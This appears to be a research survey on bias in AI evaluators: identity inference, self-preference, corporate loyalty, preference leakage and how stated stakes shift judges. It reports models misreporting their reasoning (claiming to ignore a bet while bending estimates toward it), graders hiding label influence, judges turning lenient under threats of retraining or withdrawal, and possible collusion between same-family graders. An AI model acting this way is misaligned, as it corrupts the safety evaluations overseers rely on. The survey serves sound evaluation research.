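An evaluator can use a cue to identify a system only if it has learned to associate the two. For example, the phrase "not verifiable as stated" points to GPT-5.2 only for a reader who knows how GPT-5.2 writes. An AI evaluator gets most of this background from its training, which may also give it opinions about models and their makers and some idea of what researchers hope to find.

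### What an evaluator may have read

A model's training data probably includes release announcements, leaderboards, forum arguments about which model writes the best code, and chat transcripts pasted into blog posts. From these, an evaluator can learn which names belong to which company, the order in which models came out, and how each one writes. Developers also publish safety reports that describe their models' typical faults. An evaluator trained on OpenAI's article about goblins could link an out-of-place mention of a goblin to a recent OpenAI model, even if it had never seen that model's answers.

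Developers also publish their aims for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for even-handedness on political topics, and OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the company's models from steering users toward an agenda of their own. An evaluator trained on these documents can infer which test results each company would want.

Treutlein and colleagues used a judge with inside knowledge of its developer. Such a judge might recognize the name of an internal experiment that would mean nothing to an outside model.

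The knowledge cutoff limits what an evaluator can infer, as Choi and colleagues' results showed. But few new models have entirely new names, so an evaluator that has never heard of a "Claude Opus 7" could still work out who made it and that it is newer than the Opus models it knows. If the name is hidden, the evaluator may mistake the new model for its predecessor because the two write alike, and still identify the maker correctly.

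The cutoff does even less to hide the condition. An evaluator only needs to know how safety training usually changes a model's answers to guess that checkpoint B has had it.

### The same code under different names

An experiment from September 2026 measured how much a name alone can change a verdict. Three open-weight models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) reviewed short Python programs and answered either MERGE, to accept the code, or TEST, to check it first. In the main version, the instructions stated that a test would take three minutes and merging a bug would waste two hours. The code stayed the same, and only a "submitted_by" tag naming its author changed.

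GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 programs for the experiment, each in a clean version and a version with one bug. The results use 63 of them. The researcher checked 10 by hand, and a Claude Fable 5.1 agent screened the other 53.

The three reviewers had different knowledge cutoffs, so the researcher also tested which names each one recognized by asking whether it knew a model and, ten times, who had developed that model. Some tags were placebos, such as an invented model name, to separate the effect of a reputation from the effect of having any name.

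With no tag and instructions in English, Qwen's probability of merging averaged about 12.5% across clean and buggy code. The table shows how different tags changed that probability, in percentage points, when the instructions were in each of three languages:

| Comparison | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo label, compared with no tag | +7.7 | −2.1 | −3.1 |
| Known model from another family, compared with no tag | +10.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
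| "Claude Opus 4.6", compared with no tag | +18.9 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| Qwen's own family, compared with other known models | −5.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| American models, compared with Chinese ones | +2.7 | −1.2 | −3.9 |

In English, a known model's name added 10.0 points and a meaningless placebo label added 7.7, so most of the benefit came from having any name rather than from the model's reputation. However, every one of Anthropic's Claude names did better than every Qwen name and every placebo.

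The result for "Claude Opus 4.6" is odd because the model came out in 2026, and the researcher believed that none of the reviewers could recognize names from 2025 or 2026. If that is right, Qwen's response to the new name probably reflected the reputation of earlier Claude models.

A placebo label made Qwen more likely to merge when the instructions were in English and less likely when they were in Polish or Chinese, even though the code and the tag were identical in all three versions.

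The pattern differed for the other reviewers. Any name made gpt-oss less likely to merge, and "an external assistant" lowered the probability by 20 points. Among model names, OpenAI's lowered it least and Gemma's lowered it most, changing 34 of gpt-oss's 126 decisions from MERGE to TEST. Qwen, by contrast, was least likely to merge under its own family's names in English, and Gemma's probability of merging was in the middle for Google's models.

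In the main English test, correlations between the three reviewers' preferences ranged from −0.25 to +0.15, and none was clearly different from zero. The preferences should have agreed if all three reviewers had learned the same ranking of models from the web. They weren't just noise, because each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.96 between two halves of the data. A tester therefore can't correct for reputation with one general adjustment, and would have to measure its effect for each evaluator, and probably for each language.

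The experiment was small. All three reviewers were open-weight models with reasoning turned off, and one model wrote all the code. The reviewers also saw the author's name, which a blinded evaluator would have to infer.

Famous people's names can have a similar effect. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. An endorsement from Elon Musk or Peter Thiel shifted its answers by about 13 percentage points compared with one from Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. A famous investor's backing may be evidence that a plan will succeed, so the shift isn't necessarily all bias. But the model could tell the names apart in this way only because it had learned who Musk and Thiel are.

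### Evaluators that favor their own maker

An evaluator can favor its own maker only if it knows who made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* shows how much self-preference depends on this knowledge. The researchers gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to put one of two model names after each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on the companies' public websites, favored themselves in 87% to 98% of their choices, where 50% would be neutral.

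When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, the favoritism vanished, and the figures fell to 51% and 53%. This is probably because the website gives the model a hidden instruction that begins "You are ChatGPT", and the programming interface does not. When the researchers added a line identifying GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the figures rose back to 91% and 94%. When the line identified it as Gemini or Claude, the model favored that rival in more than 99% of its choices. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar but less extreme.

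The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google in 98% of its choices when it was assigned the ChatGPT identity, and in 10% when it was assigned the Gemini identity. The assigned identity also affected ratings, though much less. As "ChatGPT", GPT-4o scored the safety of a medical chatbot at 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. As "Gemini", it gave the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12.

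A judge run through an API might therefore be neutral only because it can't identify itself by name. Testers shouldn't rely on this with newer models, which usually can.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested newer models with questions in which the company named should make no difference to the answer:

- In AI Bubble, a user who is thinking of investing in a company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years.
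- In AGI Tweet, the user quotes a tweet that criticizes language models and tags a company, then asks how likely it is that any company will reach human-level AI with such models.
- In Job Offer, the user is considering a better-paid but duller job at another company, and asks for research on how much an interesting job matters.

Claude models favored Anthropic in all three. In Job Offer, for example, when the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. GPT models showed no favoritism toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

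A fourth test, Agentic Grading, is much closer to an evaluator's work. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) had to choose the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Claude models and two GPT models. An unbiased grader would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labeled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labeled GPT-4o 26%. Codex treated these two labels equally on the proofs but favored GPT-4o on general questions. Neither agent told the user that the labels influenced its choices.

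Both agents also preferred labels of more capable models, so some of their apparent loyalty might be a belief that those models are better. Betley and colleagues asked the models to rate the capabilities of the labeled models, but the ratings did not explain the choice between Opus 3 and GPT-4o. They also warn that they developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than the others.

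A larger study looked at how models discuss their makers' controversies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. The questions included whether the story was accurate and whether the user should boycott the company. Judge models scored how favorable each answer was to the company. The researchers then estimated how much more favorable each company's models were toward their own maker than one would expect from the model, the story, the question and the judge. A score of 1 would mean total loyalty and 0 none:

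| Company | Favoritism toward own maker |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four effects are statistically very strong, and the last three are indistinguishable from zero. At each of the four companies with an effect, the newest model tested was the least partial or tied for least partial.

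Correcting for the models' knowledge cutoffs barely changed these estimates, with Anthropic's falling from 0.047 to 0.045. Cutoffs could have distorted the results because models sometimes suspect that news from after their cutoff is fake. A keyword search found such doubts in 22% of the Claude models' answers about Anthropic stories, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies.

Finke and Casper also checked their judges for bias when a story was about the judge's own maker, and detected none. The judges were given the company in each story but not which model had written the answer. Because the check compared stories about the judge's maker with other stories, it doesn't show whether judges recognized or favored answers written by their maker's models.

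These studies suggest that some models favor their maker and others don't, and that the bias is usually small in recent models. It also varies with the task. OpenAI's models were neutral in three of the *Value Leakage* tests but slightly favored the company on controversies. A tester therefore can't assume that an evaluator will be lenient just because it shares a maker with the system under test.

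### When the tested model learned from the evaluator

An evaluator can also favor a model without knowing whose it is, if the model's training data came from the evaluator or one of its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the evaluator can be related to the model that wrote the training data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer fine-tuned the other model or trained it on the other's outputs.
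- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged which copy answered standard questions better.

Let W(*i*, *j*) be student *i*'s win rate when model *j* is the judge, where student *i* learned from model *i*. Student *i*'s average over the two judges is A*ᵢ* = [W(*i*, *i*) + W(*i*, *j*)]/2. The preference leakage score is

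½ × {[W(*i*, *i*) − A*ᵢ*]/A*ᵢ* + [W(*j*, *j*) − A*ⱼ*]/A*ⱼ*}

The score is the amount by which each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges, divided by that average. If the two students were equally good and each teacher preferred its own student 60% of the time, each student's average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Score |
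|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with new instructions | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, with the same instructions | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new student, so the judge's preferences persisted through two rounds of training. The effect isn't universal, since scores were close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

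These judges did not seem to recognize their students. When asked to, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small trained classifier identified which of three teachers a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy. The judges may instead have favored a style that resembled their own. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

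Preference leakage could affect the A/B example even if the blinding worked. If the developer's flagship model wrote the examples for B's safety training, B may have picked up some of the flagship's style, and the flagship may then score B's transcripts too high. The effect would probably be smaller than in these experiments, because A and B share most of their training. Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

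### How a study's design reveals the hoped-for result

An evaluator may also work out what the researcher wants to find. Suppose that the tester in the A/B example has removed every name, path and date. The evaluator might still notice three things:

- The rubric gives low harm scores for refusals and safety warnings, so the study is about safety, and low scores are the good ones.
- A second metric counts harmless requests that the model refused. Researchers often add such a metric to check that safety training hasn't made a model too cautious, so one of the models has probably had such training.
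- Every prompt appears twice, with two similar answers, one more careful than the other. This is typical of a comparison between a model before and after a change.

An evaluator trained on many papers about safety training could conclude that the researchers hope the more careful model scores better. An evaluator that scores one transcript at a time would not see transcripts in pairs but would still see the rubric.

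Knowing the hypothesis gives the evaluator a reason to take *δ* points off B's harm scores, but it can bias the comparison this way only if it can also tell which transcripts are B's. In this case, the carefulness of the answers is itself a cue to which transcripts are B's.

Some evaluation prompts state the purpose of the test. Finke and Casper told their judges that the questions were meant to show how a model responds to information unfavorable to a particular company. This probably helped the judges apply the rubric, but it also gave them most of the hypothesis. They would only have had to guess that the study compared a company's own models with everyone else's.

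Leaving out the purpose is also risky, because the evaluator may invent one. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research with language models, a model that sees one version of an experiment tends to imagine a scenario around it. For instance, a model asked whether it would buy a product at a high price might assume that rival products are expensive too. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) therefore recommends telling the model what the experiment varies and how, which is the opposite of blinding. That advice is for models that play the part of human participants, though, and the same information could reveal to an evaluator the result the researcher hopes for.

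Small changes to a prompt can also change a verdict, even when they reveal no hypothesis. When Camuffo and colleagues asked which business plan was "better written" instead of which was more likely to succeed, the answers shifted by about 13 percentage points. Asking about success "as an environmental activist" instead of as an investor shifted them by 69 points. These figures come from a single pair of plans, but they suggest that testers should be careful about giving an evaluator a role such as "safety researcher", which might carry its own expectations.

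### Whether models can predict results, and whether they lean toward them

Language models are fairly good at predicting the results of machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing a machine-learning program and tested whether each one raised or lowered the program's score. Five models saw each idea, the code and the current score, and predicted the new score.

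Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. The models were worse at predicting the size of a change. Opus 5.5's predictions shared 49% of their variation with the actual results, and Kimi K3's shared 13%. All five models underestimated large changes. Three of the models had also written the ideas, and they were no more optimistic about their own ideas than the other models were.

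Earlier work suggests the same. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that beat human experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work, and also worked on unpublished ideas. Models do much worse in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry, the models' accuracy was about 20% whether or not they were confident. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they judged a result more predictable.

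However, even an incorrect expectation can bias a score. An evaluator that wrongly expects safety training to work could give B the benefit of the doubt. The hoped-for result is also probably easier to guess than the actual one, since researchers who test a safety intervention nearly always hope it works.

The best evidence that models lean toward a desirable result comes from another test in *Value Leakage*. Betley and colleagues asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time.

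Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the good side of the bet about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. Claude models often revised their assumptions until the estimate fell on that side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. The bias was about as strong when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 meters naked. Claude models also tended to give estimates that let the user, rather than the friend, choose the charity.

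Scoring a transcript is a little like making such an estimate, since a harm score of 4 is often as defensible as a 5. An evaluator might choose the 4 if it thinks a successful safety intervention would be good for the world or would please the person running the test. But the bet specified exactly which answers would lead to the good outcome, and a blinded evaluator would have to work this out.

No published study seems to have tested this on safety evaluations. Researchers could show an evaluator the rubric and transcripts from a real safety test and ask it to guess the hypothesis. They could also have it score the same transcripts twice, first with a prompt implying that they hope for improvement, then with one implying that they hope for no change.

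## How a known or guessed identity changes verdicts

An evaluator's scores may change because the tester tells it which system produced the material, or because it infers this itself. The first case is much easier to study. In a label swap, a researcher keeps an answer fixed, changes the label naming its source, and compares the scores. Most of the evidence on how identity affects verdicts comes from label swaps, even though a blinded evaluator never sees a label.

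In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both cases with the same judges and material.

### Ten judges and material without a writing style

Chae and colleagues started with 200 one-sentence ingredients for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose the 20 they considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The models didn't write the stories, and they all chose from the same list, so the wording of the sentences couldn't reveal which model had chosen them. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its choices for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by chance.

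The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, scoring each from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave the other models' selections. This could be self-preference, or some models may have made better selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

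To separate the two explanations, Chae and colleagues modeled each score as a sum:

score = constant + *β* × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge's severity + selecting model's quality + quality of this selection

*β*, the number of points a judge adds for its own work, was 0.18 with all ten judges included. But two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. Without those two, *β* fell to 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.05.

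This result is a little fragile because it depends on leaving out two judges. However, when Chae and colleagues kept all ten and let *β* vary by judge, the average was again not clearly different from zero. The judges differed a lot in that analysis, so some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

The second experiment used 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection twice more, once with the label "your own selection" and once with "another language model".

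The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Who had really made the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The table shows six of the ten judges. The first column of numbers is the raw gap without labels, and the other two show how far each label moved the score from its unlabeled level:

| Judge | Own minus others, no labels | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
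|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

GPT-5.5 took points off work labeled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 added points to work labeled as its own. Both have the same effect in a comparison, widening the gap by about 0.3 points. Grok and the Qwen model gave their own selections lower scores when authorship was hidden, but gave higher scores to anything labeled as theirs.

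In the unlabeled condition, the judges probably didn't recognize their own selections, since even a trained classifier was right only half the time and the judges had no training examples. Chae and colleagues suggest this too, but they didn't ask the judges to guess the source. The unlabeled result therefore doesn't show that judges ignore a source they have recognized.

They also repeated the label swap on 90 research proposals that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. As a share of the scale, this is about a third of the effect on story selections. But the label lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points.

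### Labels that name a company, and labels that promise quality

Chae and colleagues chose the phrase "Your own selection" because it contains no model name. They describe a 2025 experiment by Saraf and others, in which three commercial models judged blog posts with true, false or no attributions. The Claude label raised scores and the Gemini label lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore seemed to be biased toward posts labeled as its own, and Gemini against them, but both patterns could come from how the judges responded to the two names in general. The experiment with the "submitted_by" tag included placebo labels because it faced the same problem.

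In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) swapped names in a more technical setting. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose security measures against seven kinds of cyberattack, such as ransomware, on several budgets. The same four models then rated the plans from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"), first without names and then with the names rotated, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's carried Gemini's, and so on.

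When a plan was labeled with the judge's own name, ChatGPT's scores rose by 0.33 points on average and Claude's by 0.11, while Gemini's fell by 0.26 and Grok's by 0.19. The average change across all four judges was zero. With 27 comparisons per judge, effects of this size may be little more than noise.

Malacaria and Zhang found a far larger effect with a different kind of label. They deliberately built one very poor plan for each attack and budget, and computed the best possible plan with an optimization program. Calling the poor plan the "optimal defender" raised its average score from 1.76 to 3.44, while calling the best plan a "poor strategy" lowered its score by 0.44 points.

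The effect of the "optimal" label depended on the grading instructions. When the judges had to assess how far each plan reduced the risk of a successful attack, the mislabeled poor plan beat the unlabeled best plan in 26% of cases. This rose to 43% with vaguer instructions about strengths and weaknesses, and to 71% when the judges also gave numerical scores instead of categories.

A condition label is often partly a claim about quality. In the example of checkpoints A and B, a folder name such as "ckpt-B-safety" implies that B should be safer, much as "optimal" implied to these judges that a plan should be good. A leaked condition might therefore bias verdicts more than a leaked company name. However, no experiment described here has compared the two directly, and "safety-trained" is a weaker claim than "optimal".

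### Label swaps that found little favoritism

Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article, describes a test of two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3. Each graded 25 pieces of Python code at five levels of quality. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author. They found no meaningful favoritism by either agent toward its own company. Claude graded code labeled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally. Codex slightly preferred its own label to Claude's, and both agents gave somewhat better grades to code they believed a human had written.

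This seems to conflict with the favoritism that Betley and colleagues found in Claude Code's grading, but a label could sway the verdict more easily in their task. Their agents had to pick one of four answers by the same model, and those answers may have been so close in quality that even a slight preference could decide the choice. In the Free Systems test, the agents graded good and bad code, so they had much more in the code itself to base a grade on.

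The agents were much less neutral in other roles. When Free Systems asked them to design an evaluation and choose a model as the judge, each nearly always chose one from its own maker. Claude Code did so 92% of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor. The same Claude model did so only 7% of the time through the programming interface, without Claude Code's added instructions. A tester who lets a coding agent set up an evaluation may therefore get a judge from the agent's maker without choosing it.

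Anthropic has tested its models for leniency toward other Claude models, the bias that would matter most in its safety work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that it often has Claude models review transcripts of other Claude models. A reviewer that recognized another Claude model might collude with it, deliberately or not, by judging it too leniently.

For the test, a small Claude model produced transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told each grader either that the transcript came from Claude or that it came from another company's leading model, then asked for a safety score on a ten-point scale.

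- Claude Haiku 4.5 favored transcripts labeled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of the four versions of the test.
- Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 favored the Claude label by less than 0.2 points.
- An early version of Claude Mythos Preview favored it by less than 0.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

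These effects are small, and the evidence is directly relevant because the graders were scoring agents for safety. But if a developer's model beat a competitor's by half a point, a bias of 0.2 points would account for two fifths of the lead.

Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognize its own work. The test therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't address the worry that prompted it, which was that a grader might recognize a transcript without a label.

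In the same document, Claude Opus 4.6 graded how well four Claude models followed Anthropic's constitution, using about 1,000 transcripts per model. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader's biases could affect these scores but doubts that they had much influence, citing a self-preference test in the Opus 4.6 system card. If that test also relied on stated labels, it is only weak evidence that the grader was unbiased on unlabeled transcripts. Because all four were Claude models, the comparison could have been distorted only if the grader preferred one of them over the others.

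### When the judge knows what depends on the score

An evaluator that knows what it is testing may also know or guess what will happen after the test. For example, an unreleased checkpoint in a safety test is probably awaiting a release decision. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information changes verdicts.

Three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model, labeled 1,520 answers "safe" or "unsafe". The answers ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, and each model judged all of them under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral. Each of the other three added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

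The judges became more lenient, mostly on borderline answers, such as one that accurately describes dangerous chemical reactions and leaves out the safety warnings. The table shows the share of borderline answers that each judge called unsafe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Withdrawal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
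| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest drop, 9.8 percentage points, came when DeepSeek-R1 was told that good scores would lead to wide release. Threats of retraining and withdrawal produced drops of at most 7.1 and 5.3 points on these answers, though the paper's abstract could give the impression that they had the largest effect. Gupta and colleagues had predicted the opposite result for wide release, because a judge that cared about the consequences should be stricter when a dangerous model might reach millions of people. They suggest that training may have made models inclined to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

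A simpler possibility is that any added context would have changed the verdicts, whether or not it mentioned consequences. The neutral instructions were a single sentence calling the judge a helpful assistant, while the other three versions added a paragraph marked as important context. A fifth version with an equally long paragraph about something irrelevant would have served as a placebo label, showing whether the consequences themselves mattered.

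The average effect is also smaller than the headline figure. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each judge and type of consequence, across HarmBench and a second benchmark, WildGuard. But the detailed results in their appendix average to a drop of about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only about 0.5 on WildGuard, where Qwen became slightly stricter. Some of the leniency made the verdicts more accurate, because the judges had been calling some harmless answers unsafe.

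Still, an effect on borderline answers can matter a lot in a safety test, because two checkpoints are most likely to differ on those answers. If the evaluator believed that only B was up for release, it might apply this leniency to B's transcripts alone. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so a tester who read it would have found no warning.

### Whether self-preference is real

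Most of the evidence so far comes from judges whose instructions included information about the source or the stakes. Judges can also favor their own outputs without that information, but researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is real.

A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, not out of bias. Researchers can rule this out by looking only at questions the judge answered wrongly, where choosing its own answer is always a mistake. But those are also the questions the judge finds hard. If it couldn't solve a problem, it may be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct and so pick the wrong one about half the time, regardless of who wrote it.

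Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They first measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question by another model, and measured again. The difference is the part that could be self-preference:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

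Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time. Earlier studies would have counted the whole 50% as bias, but only 5 percentage points depend on the answer being its own.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On the two sets of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

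The remaining 10.4% is an average, and it conceals a pattern. These are the results for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Judge | Chooses its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
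| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

More self-preference remained after the control in larger models. The Llama and Gemma judges showed a similar trend on MMLU, but the pattern was less regular on math and programming tests, and the largest Qwen judge's figure comes from only 50 questions. Most of the judges in this study were small or old by current standards, so the 89.6% figure may overstate how much of a leading model's self-preference is measurement error. Roytburg and colleagues don't dispute that self-preference exists.

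*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions with objectively correct answers. In one part of the study, twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The same models then read the programs and predicted whether they would pass each of thousands of automatic tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check the predictions.

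A judge's self-preference ratio is based only on tests that a program failed. It is the rate at which the judge wrongly marks those tests as passed for programs it wrote, divided by its average rate for programs by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Error rate, own programs | Error rate, unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
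| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 wrote the best programs, so its rare mistakes may have been subtle ones that any judge would miss. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard all twelve judges found them to assess. GPT-5's ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three. They also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, and found a ratio of 5.45. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, but a large part remains.

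The effect was much weaker on IFEval, where judges check whether an answer follows simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. On HealthBench, which scores medical advice against more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after correcting for its general leniency. The two Llama 4 models scored their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

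These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Both studies found that crude measurements exaggerate self-preference, and that some self-preference remains when it is measured better. They disagree about how much remains, and they tested different generations of models on different tasks.

### Shared mistakes or self-recognition

Neither study shows that the judge identified whose work it was reading. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write a program that fails a test, and when it later judges that program, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way and predict a pass. This error would look like self-preference, and blinding would not remove it. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake, and the results were consistent. Pombal and colleagues' check with tests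 that both models had failed doesn't rule out this error, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

Pombal and colleagues did look for a link with recognition. In a separate question, they asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. They then calculated the self-preference ratio for a judge's own answers, depending on whether it had recognized them:

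| Material | Recognized as its own | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On programming tasks, the judges were lenient toward their own programs when they recognized them and rather strict when they didn't. This is the best evidence here that an unstated inference can change a verdict, because the judges scored the programs without labels. On simple instructions, recognition made little difference.

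The link is only a correlation. Davidson and colleagues found that models often claim as their own whichever answer looks best to them. If these judges did the same, they would claim the programs they already believed were correct, and the favorable verdict would explain the recognition. Length may also contribute, because long programs are harder to check. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest. The nine judges in the recognition test also didn't include GPT-5 or any Claude model, so we don't know whether recognition explains the strongest results.

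### Why a label's effect is not the size of a guess's effect

The 0.43-point effect in Chae and colleagues' experiment, the "optimal" plan and Anthropic's small bias all came from stated labels. Gupta and colleagues also stated the consequences. The self-preference experiments used no labels, but only one of them, Pombal and colleagues' recognition test, connects a judge's belief about the source to its verdict.

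One could fill this gap by assuming, perhaps wrongly, that a guess acts like a weaker label. Suppose an evaluator guesses the source of a share *q* of the answers it scores, the guess is right with probability *p*, and acting on it moves the score by *δ*. By extension of the earlier formula, identity inference then adds a bias of *q*(2*p* − 1)*δ* to the score difference between two systems. A label swap in effect sets *q* and *p* to 1 and measures *δ*. If a judge guessed half the time, was right 75% of the time, and treated a guess exactly like a label worth 0.43 points, the bias would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.11 points.

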